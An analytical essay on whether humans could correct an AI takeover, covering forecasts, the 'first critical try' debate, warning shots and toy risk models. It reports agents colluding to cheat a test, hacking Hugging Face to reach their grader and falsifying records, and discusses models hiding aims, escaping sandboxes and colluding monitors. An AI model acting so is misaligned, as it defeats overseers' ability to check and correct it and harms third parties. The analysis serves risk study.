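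In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel of several hundred experts to repeatedly answer questions about AI. On average, its members gave a 23% chance that by the end of 2030 the world would most resemble a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI outdoes any human software engineer and finishes years of research in days or weeks. They gave 28% to a slow scenario, in which AI remains a useful assistant.

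Some forecasters now expect much faster progress. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. Previously, the team member who expected it soonest had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The team now gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company. Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW.

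These forecasts are about capability, and a system that beats experts at their work will not necessarily seek power or be able to take it. The dates are also not very reliable, since a single update moved them by years. But if the new dates are even roughly right, the median sceptic of 2023 would have to expect AI to outperform people at nearly everything for four centuries before displacing them as the main force in the world. The new dates can also be checked soon, unlike an estimate for 2100.

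### How much the estimates are worth

The 2023 debate cannot show how many informed people hold either view, because the organisers chose participants for their disagreement. Each side also had only eleven people, and the sceptics' final individual estimates still ranged from 0.0001% to 2%. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, also funds AI safety work, and its staff recommended many of the worried participants. This may have affected which arguments the sceptics heard, though the institute chose the sceptics itself.

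Answers to hypothetical questions were especially unstable. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what participants would think if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the worried participants' median estimate of the later risk of existential catastrophe was 37%. After they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, their median was 17%, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Some presumably saw such disasters as proof of danger, while others saw them as warnings that would finally make governments act, and the historical record contains examples of both.

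*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objects to using single probabilities. It describes a die that has a star on one face and might have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6, and a single number would hide how much of that range comes from ignorance. CSET argues that ignorance matters more than randomness with AI. Giving a range would be more honest about takeover too, but a government deciding how much to spend on prevention still has to judge where in the range the truth lies.

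Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that stayed open for an average of 214 days. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) examined predictions over periods as long as 25 years. On some subjects, experts still did better than someone who simply projected past rates forward, but they were much less accurate than over two years or less. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because forecasters learn too slowly whether they were right. The problem is worse for AI takeover, because forecasters could observe at most one takeover.

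## What made correction possible, and whether it survives a system that can outthink its overseers

Since nobody can practise handling AI takeovers, people have to judge the danger partly by how they controlled other dangers. The table compares the main cases. A failure counts as survivable if the affected society could still respond afterwards, however many people died.

| Case | Could society survive the first failure? | Could people see it? | Could they judge the cause? | Did correction outrun the harm? | Did the hazard react to oversight? |
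|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Increasingly | Only where people caused it |
| Year 2000 bug | Yes | Yes, in tests | Yes, years ahead | Yes | No |
| Ozone loss | Yes | After a delay | Yes, before the damage | Yes, narrowly | No |
| Leaded petrol | Yes | Hardly | Some doctors could | No | No, but its makers did |
| Steam boilers | Yes | Yes | Not for decades | No | No |
| Airliners | Yes | Yes | Usually, after an investigation | Usually | No |
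| Nuclear war | Perhaps not | Near misses often stayed secret | Usually, for near misses | No war to correct so far | Rival governments did |
| Automated trading | Yes | Yes | Not at first | Yes, through automatic halts | Some traders did |
| Computer attacks | Yes | Usually | Usually | Not with the fastest worms | Yes |
| Spanish conquests | Briefly | Yes | Too late | No | Yes |
| Extinction of large animals | Yes | No | No | No | There was no oversight |
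| Chatbot faults | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No |

Whenever people corrected a danger after it had done serious harm, the first failure had left them able to try again. A nuclear war might not leave them able to, and so far people have avoided one rather than recovered from one. But surviving a failure is not enough to ensure that it gets corrected. Large animals had thousands of years to respond to human hunters, and most of the species still died out.

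People have solved problems even when one of the other conditions was missing. An exchange stopped the flash crash before anyone knew its cause. Governments removed lead from petrol although its harm was almost invisible, and engineers took about a century to make boilers safe. Security engineers have coped with attackers who study their defences. In these cases something else made up for the missing condition. The trading halt gave people time, and boiler explosions did only local damage, so slow institutions could catch up.

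The Aztecs and Incas lacked several of the conditions for correction. They understood the Spaniards' intentions too late, could not respond fast enough, and faced opponents who changed their plans. People who fear an AI takeover expect a similar combination.

### Bostrom's objection to trial and error

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the central objection in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper about dangers that could wipe out Earth's intelligent life or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom wrote that such dangers offer "no opportunity to learn from errors", so people must foresee them and pay for prevention in advance. He also doubted that existing institutions would help much. People developed their habits of dealing with risk through accidents, epidemics and wars, all of which left survivors who could do better next time.

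Bostrom considers the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, the earliest human-made existential risk, because some of those involved worried it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists could not test this safely, so they calculated that it would not happen, and they were right. Humanity can therefore get something right without trial and error. But the physicists had reliable equations for nuclear reactions, and nobody has comparable ones for the behaviour of an advanced AI system.

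Bostrom's claim is true almost by definition, since a disaster that kills everyone leaves nobody to learn from it, but it doesn't show that such a disaster is likely. Joe Carlsmith points out that anyone who drinks from a bottle of water gets only one chance to be right that it contains no deadly poison. People drink anyway because they have excellent reasons to think the water is safe. The lack of a second chance matters when failure is reasonably likely and people can't learn enough beforehand to make it unlikely.

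Forbidding errors also has a downside. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that a society which allows no trials until someone has proved them safe will keep its existing hazards, because it gives up the chance to find something better. If AI is delayed for a long time, new medicines could be too. This is a good argument against applying Bostrom's rule to every new product, but a much weaker one against applying it to a trial that could end all later trials.

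### Yudkowsky's first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about AI for more than two decades, applied the objection to AI in a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. At some point AI systems will be able to take over if they try.
2. Until then, developers can experiment only on systems that could not take over.
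3. The first systems that could take over will differ from those earlier ones in ways that matter, including their ability to recognise that they would succeed.
4. Developers' methods therefore have to work the first time under conditions that nobody has been able to test.
5. If the methods fail, nobody will be in a position to correct them.

Yudkowsky calls this moment the first critical try. In 2026 he restated the argument with examples from engineering and war. One was NASA's Viking 1 lander on Mars, which was designed to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 engineers sent an update to protect the battery, and it accidentally overwrote the software that aimed the antenna. The error left the lander unable to receive a correction.

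Another spacecraft, Mars Observer, cost $813 million and went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to orbit Mars. Most likely, fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the physics and had tested the spacecraft on the ground, but no test had reproduced 11 months of weightlessness in a vacuum.

Yudkowsky's third example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 to apply the lessons of the First World War. In May 1940 German forces came through the Ardennes, a forest that French commanders had expected to delay them for at least three days. France had taken a decade to build its defences and could not rebuild them in a week.

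He says he never claimed that experience is useless. NASA learned a great deal from earlier spacecraft, but not enough to save Mars Observer. He compares testing a weaker AI system to lending somebody ten dollars to find out whether they would steal a billion. The borrower's character may be the same in both cases, but only the larger sum is worth stealing.

The examples show that careful, well-funded experts can fail at something they cannot repeat. They do not show how often this happens, because Yudkowsky chose them for their failures. Even Viking 1 landed safely and worked for six years before the fatal update. Apollo 11 put people on the Moon at the first attempt, after NASA had used earlier flights to rehearse almost everything except the landing.

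War is also an unusual example because both sides get only one try. The German attack through the Ardennes was a gamble too, and it worked. Some of Yudkowsky's readers asked whether an AI system attempting a takeover would also get only one try, since people might shut it down for good if it failed. That risk could make a cautious system wait. But stopping one attempt would not prevent the next unless people also stopped building such systems or learned to make them safe.

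### A problem as easy as the steam engine

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a chart of how hard it might be to align superintelligence, with the steam engine near the easy end. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team there, thinks developers would probably succeed if they only had to train away faults that are easy to detect, but *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* disputes this.

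The essay describes Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, a French engineer who built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Earlier steam engines had pumped water and never needed brakes, so Cugnot did not fit any, and by some accounts the vehicle hit a wall. Brakes are not especially difficult to add, but the problem would have gone unsolved if the first crash had killed everyone who might have thought of them.

In the AI version, a developer aligns a model that is almost able to take over, then builds a more capable one. The old methods fail on the new model. A few weeks of adjustment would fix them, but the model passes its tests and escapes before anybody finds the problem. Or a company knows what to do but doesn't do it, because it fears that a rival will build a more capable model first. Even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence, the essay puts the chance of extinction at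 roughly 10%.

Readers raised two good objections to the essay. Olah's chart may already allow for the lack of retries, so that a problem people must solve on the first attempt belongs further along it. Developers also train many smaller models before each large one, which may be like testing several vehicles at walking pace before building one that can kill. The story shows that disaster is possible even if the technical problem is easy, but the essay would need evidence that new and fatal faults usually appear in the last step to show that disaster is likely.

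### What earlier failures can teach

Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he argues that they can learn a lot before then. Researchers can build small models that fail in the ways people fear, and they can study deception in systems too weak to deceive anyone for long. He also sees no reason to expect a sudden leap from harmless systems to overwhelming ones. He thinks developers will probably keep training AI as its abilities gradually increase, and that earlier systems will speed up safety research before later ones become dangerous.

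Yudkowsky argued that an AI system able to hide its aims would also hide every other problem. Christiano answers that researchers can work on deception in advance and, if they solve it, can then see and study the remaining problems. His answer depends heavily on whether practice on weak deceptive systems helps with strong ones.

In a 2026 dispute over this question, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker compared alignment to aviation safety, where engineers fixed one cause of crashes after another without ever finding a grand theory. Scott Alexander replied by asking whether the same method would work on Decker. A prisoner whose guards punish every escape attempt will soon stop trying, and the guards may conclude that he no longer wants to leave. They will find out whether they are right when he becomes stronger than they are. Aircraft engineers never had this difficulty, because metal fatigues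 the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting it.

Alexander's comparison assumes that training doesn't change a system's aims, only whether it acts on them. Nobody has shown that training works this way. Punishing a child for stealing sometimes produces an honest adult and sometimes a better thief, and AI training may likewise change a system's aims or only teach it to hide them. But the comparison does show that guards cannot tell from a prisoner's good behaviour alone whether his aims have changed.

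In his reply, Christiano is more pessimistic about institutions than about science. Engineers normally improve a technology because its failures force them to. But companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. In 2019 he thought humanity had about an even chance of rising to such a challenge, and the response to COVID-19 lowered his confidence. His disagreement with Yudkowsky therefore does little to support the argument from precedent, which requires that people can learn in time and that they have enough reason to.

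### Whether there has to be a critical try

Carlsmith asks who would have the power to take over, and whether people could prevent anyone from having it. He distinguishes several situations:

- One AI system could take over alone.
- No system could do it alone, but a group could if its members cooperated.
- Many systems could push people out of power without cooperating, if enough of them sought power at around the same time.

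Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent the first situation by making sure that governments, companies and other AI systems together are always much stronger than any single AI system, so that the outcome never depends on one system's motives. The second is harder to avoid, because people would probably rely on some AI systems to restrain others. If only a superintelligent defender can stop a superintelligent hacker, the two may be able to do together what neither could do alone. People could still try to monitor or block communication between them.

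Cutting off communication would not help in the third situation. A war or a natural disaster might give many systems the same opportunity at once, or one system's revolt might prompt others to join. But if the attempts came months apart, people would have time to deal with each one before the next.

A toy calculation shows how much the distribution of power matters. Suppose that five companies each run one advanced AI system, and each system has a 10% chance of being willing to take over. If any one of them could succeed alone, the chance that at least one is both willing and able is

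1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

If a takeover needed all five, and their motives were independent, the chance would be

0.1⁵ = 0.001%.

Giving more systems enough power to take over increases the danger, while dividing power so that no small group has enough reduces it. But if the companies used similar training methods and a single flaw affected all five systems, the second figure would rise to as much as 10%. Spreading power among people and institutions that do not depend on AI would help even then.

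Getting past the first critical try would not end the danger, because developers would presumably keep building more capable systems. If each of 20 new models carried an independent 2% risk of takeover, the chance of at least one takeover would be about 33%. If the risk started at 2% and halved with each model, the total would stay below 4%. People also might not know which model was the first capable of takeover, in which case they could not save their best precautions for it.

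### Whether a warning shot would be enough

Many people who accept the argument about a critical try still expect a warning first, and Carlsmith gives a good reason to expect one. Weak systems are easier to catch and worse at predicting when they will be caught, so if misalignment is common, some of them should misbehave while people can still stop them. Recalls, new laws and international agreements might follow. Public alarm after reactor accidents did much to limit nuclear power in the United States.

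But he warns against relying on this. A company may correct the behaviour it noticed and leave the cause alone. For example, a model that developers penalise for lying may learn only to avoid the lies they can detect. Some companies and governments may also carry on despite the warning, because they expect large gains or fear their rivals. Governments have still not solved climate change, although a scientist calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. More capable systems will also produce fewer warnings, even if they are no safer, because they will be better at avoiding detection.

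Nate Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, treated COVID-19 as a practice run for how governments would respond to AI. The pandemic cost trillions of dollars and killed millions, but governments did not ban experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, even though few people profit from them. Soares concluded that governments would do no better with AI, which has enormous commercial interests behind it. Readers replied with examples of governments acting decisively: fixing the year 2000 computer bug, responding to the 11 September 2001 attacks, tracking asteroids, and an American programme that helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle weapons.

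The readers' examples show that governments sometimes respond, but a fast response may be a poor one, as the steamboat law of 1838 was.

People also have to agree that an event was a warning. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a shocking event mainly moves those who have already thought about what it would mean. A comment on the essay quotes the writer Gwern, who said after Bing's threats that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People can see the same event as evidence of a deep problem or as a small bug that Microsoft fixed in a day. More hopefully, *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests that if a model were caught clearly trying to subvert its security, that would be hard to explain away.

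#### The break-in of July 2026

The OpenAI incident came close to that description. According to METR's investigation, OpenAI noticed in June that some agents taking a hacking test had found a way to communicate. OpenAI blocked the method without working out what the agents were doing. In July about 1,200 agents set up a shared message board, realised that some of the test questions were impossible, and agreed to cheat. More than 90% of those then on the board joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the program that marked their answers.

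Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thought the incident was more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full takeover. That is a judgement, and some facts count against it. Although the agents tried to falsify the records that the marking program would check, they did little to hide from people and never discussed copying themselves to unsupervised computers.

Outsiders learned of the break-in because the victim, Hugging Face, announced it on 16 July. OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, used the case to argue for stronger reporting rules. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* cites a letter from state attorneys general about earlier "red flags" inside OpenAI, including an agent that had left instructions for later versions on how to escape the company's systems.

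People promptly disagreed about what the incident meant, as Gwern would have predicted. Peter Wallich, a former employee of the UK's AI Security Institute, called it "a clear warning shot" in Kahn and Forlini (2026), *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*. A commentary in Lawfare accepted that something real had happened but complained that OpenAI had used it to advertise how powerful its models were.

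Politicians reacted quickly. Two days after OpenAI's admission, members of the House introduced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In August a congressman proposed adding model containment rules to another bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By September OpenAI itself was asking Congress for mandatory testing and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

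Agreement was harder to reach. Senators at a hearing on 30 September were still divided over whether slowing AI would hand China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The break-in may not have been the main reason for the most promising talks. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites a report that a bipartisan Senate bill owed more to a researcher's resignation from Anthropic than to the break-in.

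The American government can act fast when it chooses to. In June it had put export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon found a way around the safeguards of one of them. Anthropic had to switch both off for everyone, and Kahn and Forlini report that the government lifted the controls two weeks later, once the company had strengthened the safeguards. The record of 2026 is better than Soares's argument suggests, but not good enough to support the optimists' case. A warning got people's attention within days, but ten weeks later Congress was still arguing about what to do. *Preparing for a warning shot* sensibly recommends planning the response beforehand, especially for events whose meaning is unclear.

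### A toy example of practice against capability

Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that practice helps and that more capable systems are harder to check. They disagree about which effect is larger. A toy example makes the disagreement easier to see. Let *f* be the chance that a new AI model has a dangerous fault, and *m* the chance that overseers miss the fault if it is there. The chance that they release a dangerous model is then

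*f* × *m*.

Developers learn from earlier models, which lowers *f*, but more capable models can hide more, which raises *m*. In an example with invented numbers, *f* starts at 40% and *m* at 5%. If developers learn quickly, *f* halves in each generation while *m* grows by half. If they learn slowly, *f* falls by only a fifth while *m* doubles.

| Generation | Fast learning: dangerous release | Fast learning: fault caught | Slow learning: dangerous release | Slow learning: fault caught |
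|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 38% | 2.0% | 38% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 19% | 3.2% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 9% | 5.1% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 4% | 8.2% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 2% | 13.1% | 3% |

With fast learning, the risk falls by a quarter in each generation, since 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. With slow learning, it rises by 60%, since 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The risk falls whenever the product of the two multipliers is below 1.

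The public would see only the faults that overseers catch, and these fall by more than 90% in both industries. By the fifth generation, both could point to an excellent safety record, but one would be about 20 times as likely as the other to release a dangerous model. This is Wentworth's problem of hidden faults, except that here the faults become harder to detect over time.

A dangerous release is not the same as a takeover. In the early generations, the model would be too weak to do lasting harm, and people would learn from the release. The numbers are frightening only if *m* is still rising when models become able to take over.

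Nobody can measure *f* or *m* for real systems, but there is some evidence about their direction. Automated researchers have reduced known faults, which should lower *f*. But Claude Mythos 5.2 slipped out of AISI's weakest sandbox unnoticed at least three times as often as earlier models. If *m* also tripled, developers would have to cut *f* by two-thirds just to keep the risk from rising. Better monitoring could bring *m* back down, or developers could wait before building the next generation. In the slow-learning case, stopping at the first generation would hold the risk at 2%.

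### Outpacing and outthinking

A system outpaces its overseers if they would understand what it was doing but cannot act in time, as happened to the people defending against the Slammer worm. It outthinks them if they would not recognise the danger even with plenty of time, the way human hunters outthought mammoths.

Society has good defences against being outpaced. People can set limits in advance, as exchanges do, and delay large payments or new permissions until someone has checked them. They can repair weaknesses before an attack and release a new model to a few users first. Machines can also monitor other machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI-assisted monitoring first detected the July intrusion, and that AI agents then helped staff reconstruct an attack of more than 17,000 recorded events.

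Speed is less useful against a system that outthinks its overseers. The House bill would give the government a way to stop a dangerous model, but officials would have to know which model to stop and when. They would need evidence the system could not fake. Researchers might get it by examining the system's internal workings, or by creating tests the system could not tell from real use. Comparing models from different developers and preferring work that people can check for themselves would also help.

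Withholding power from an AI system helps even when people cannot foresee what it would do with that power. A beginner at chess cannot predict how a grandmaster will win, but can decline to bet heavily on the game. Dividing power among many people and systems helps for the same reason. But withholding power means giving up more when the system could use it to cure diseases or win wars, and a country that refuses may have a rival that accepts.

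It is easier to build an AI monitor that is fast enough to keep up with the system it watches than one that its overseers can trust. If the monitor and that system were both misaligned and able to cooperate, this would be an example of Carlsmith's second situation.

More time would help directly against a system that is merely fast, but if the system can outthink people, more time helps only if they use it to learn how to detect what the system is hiding.
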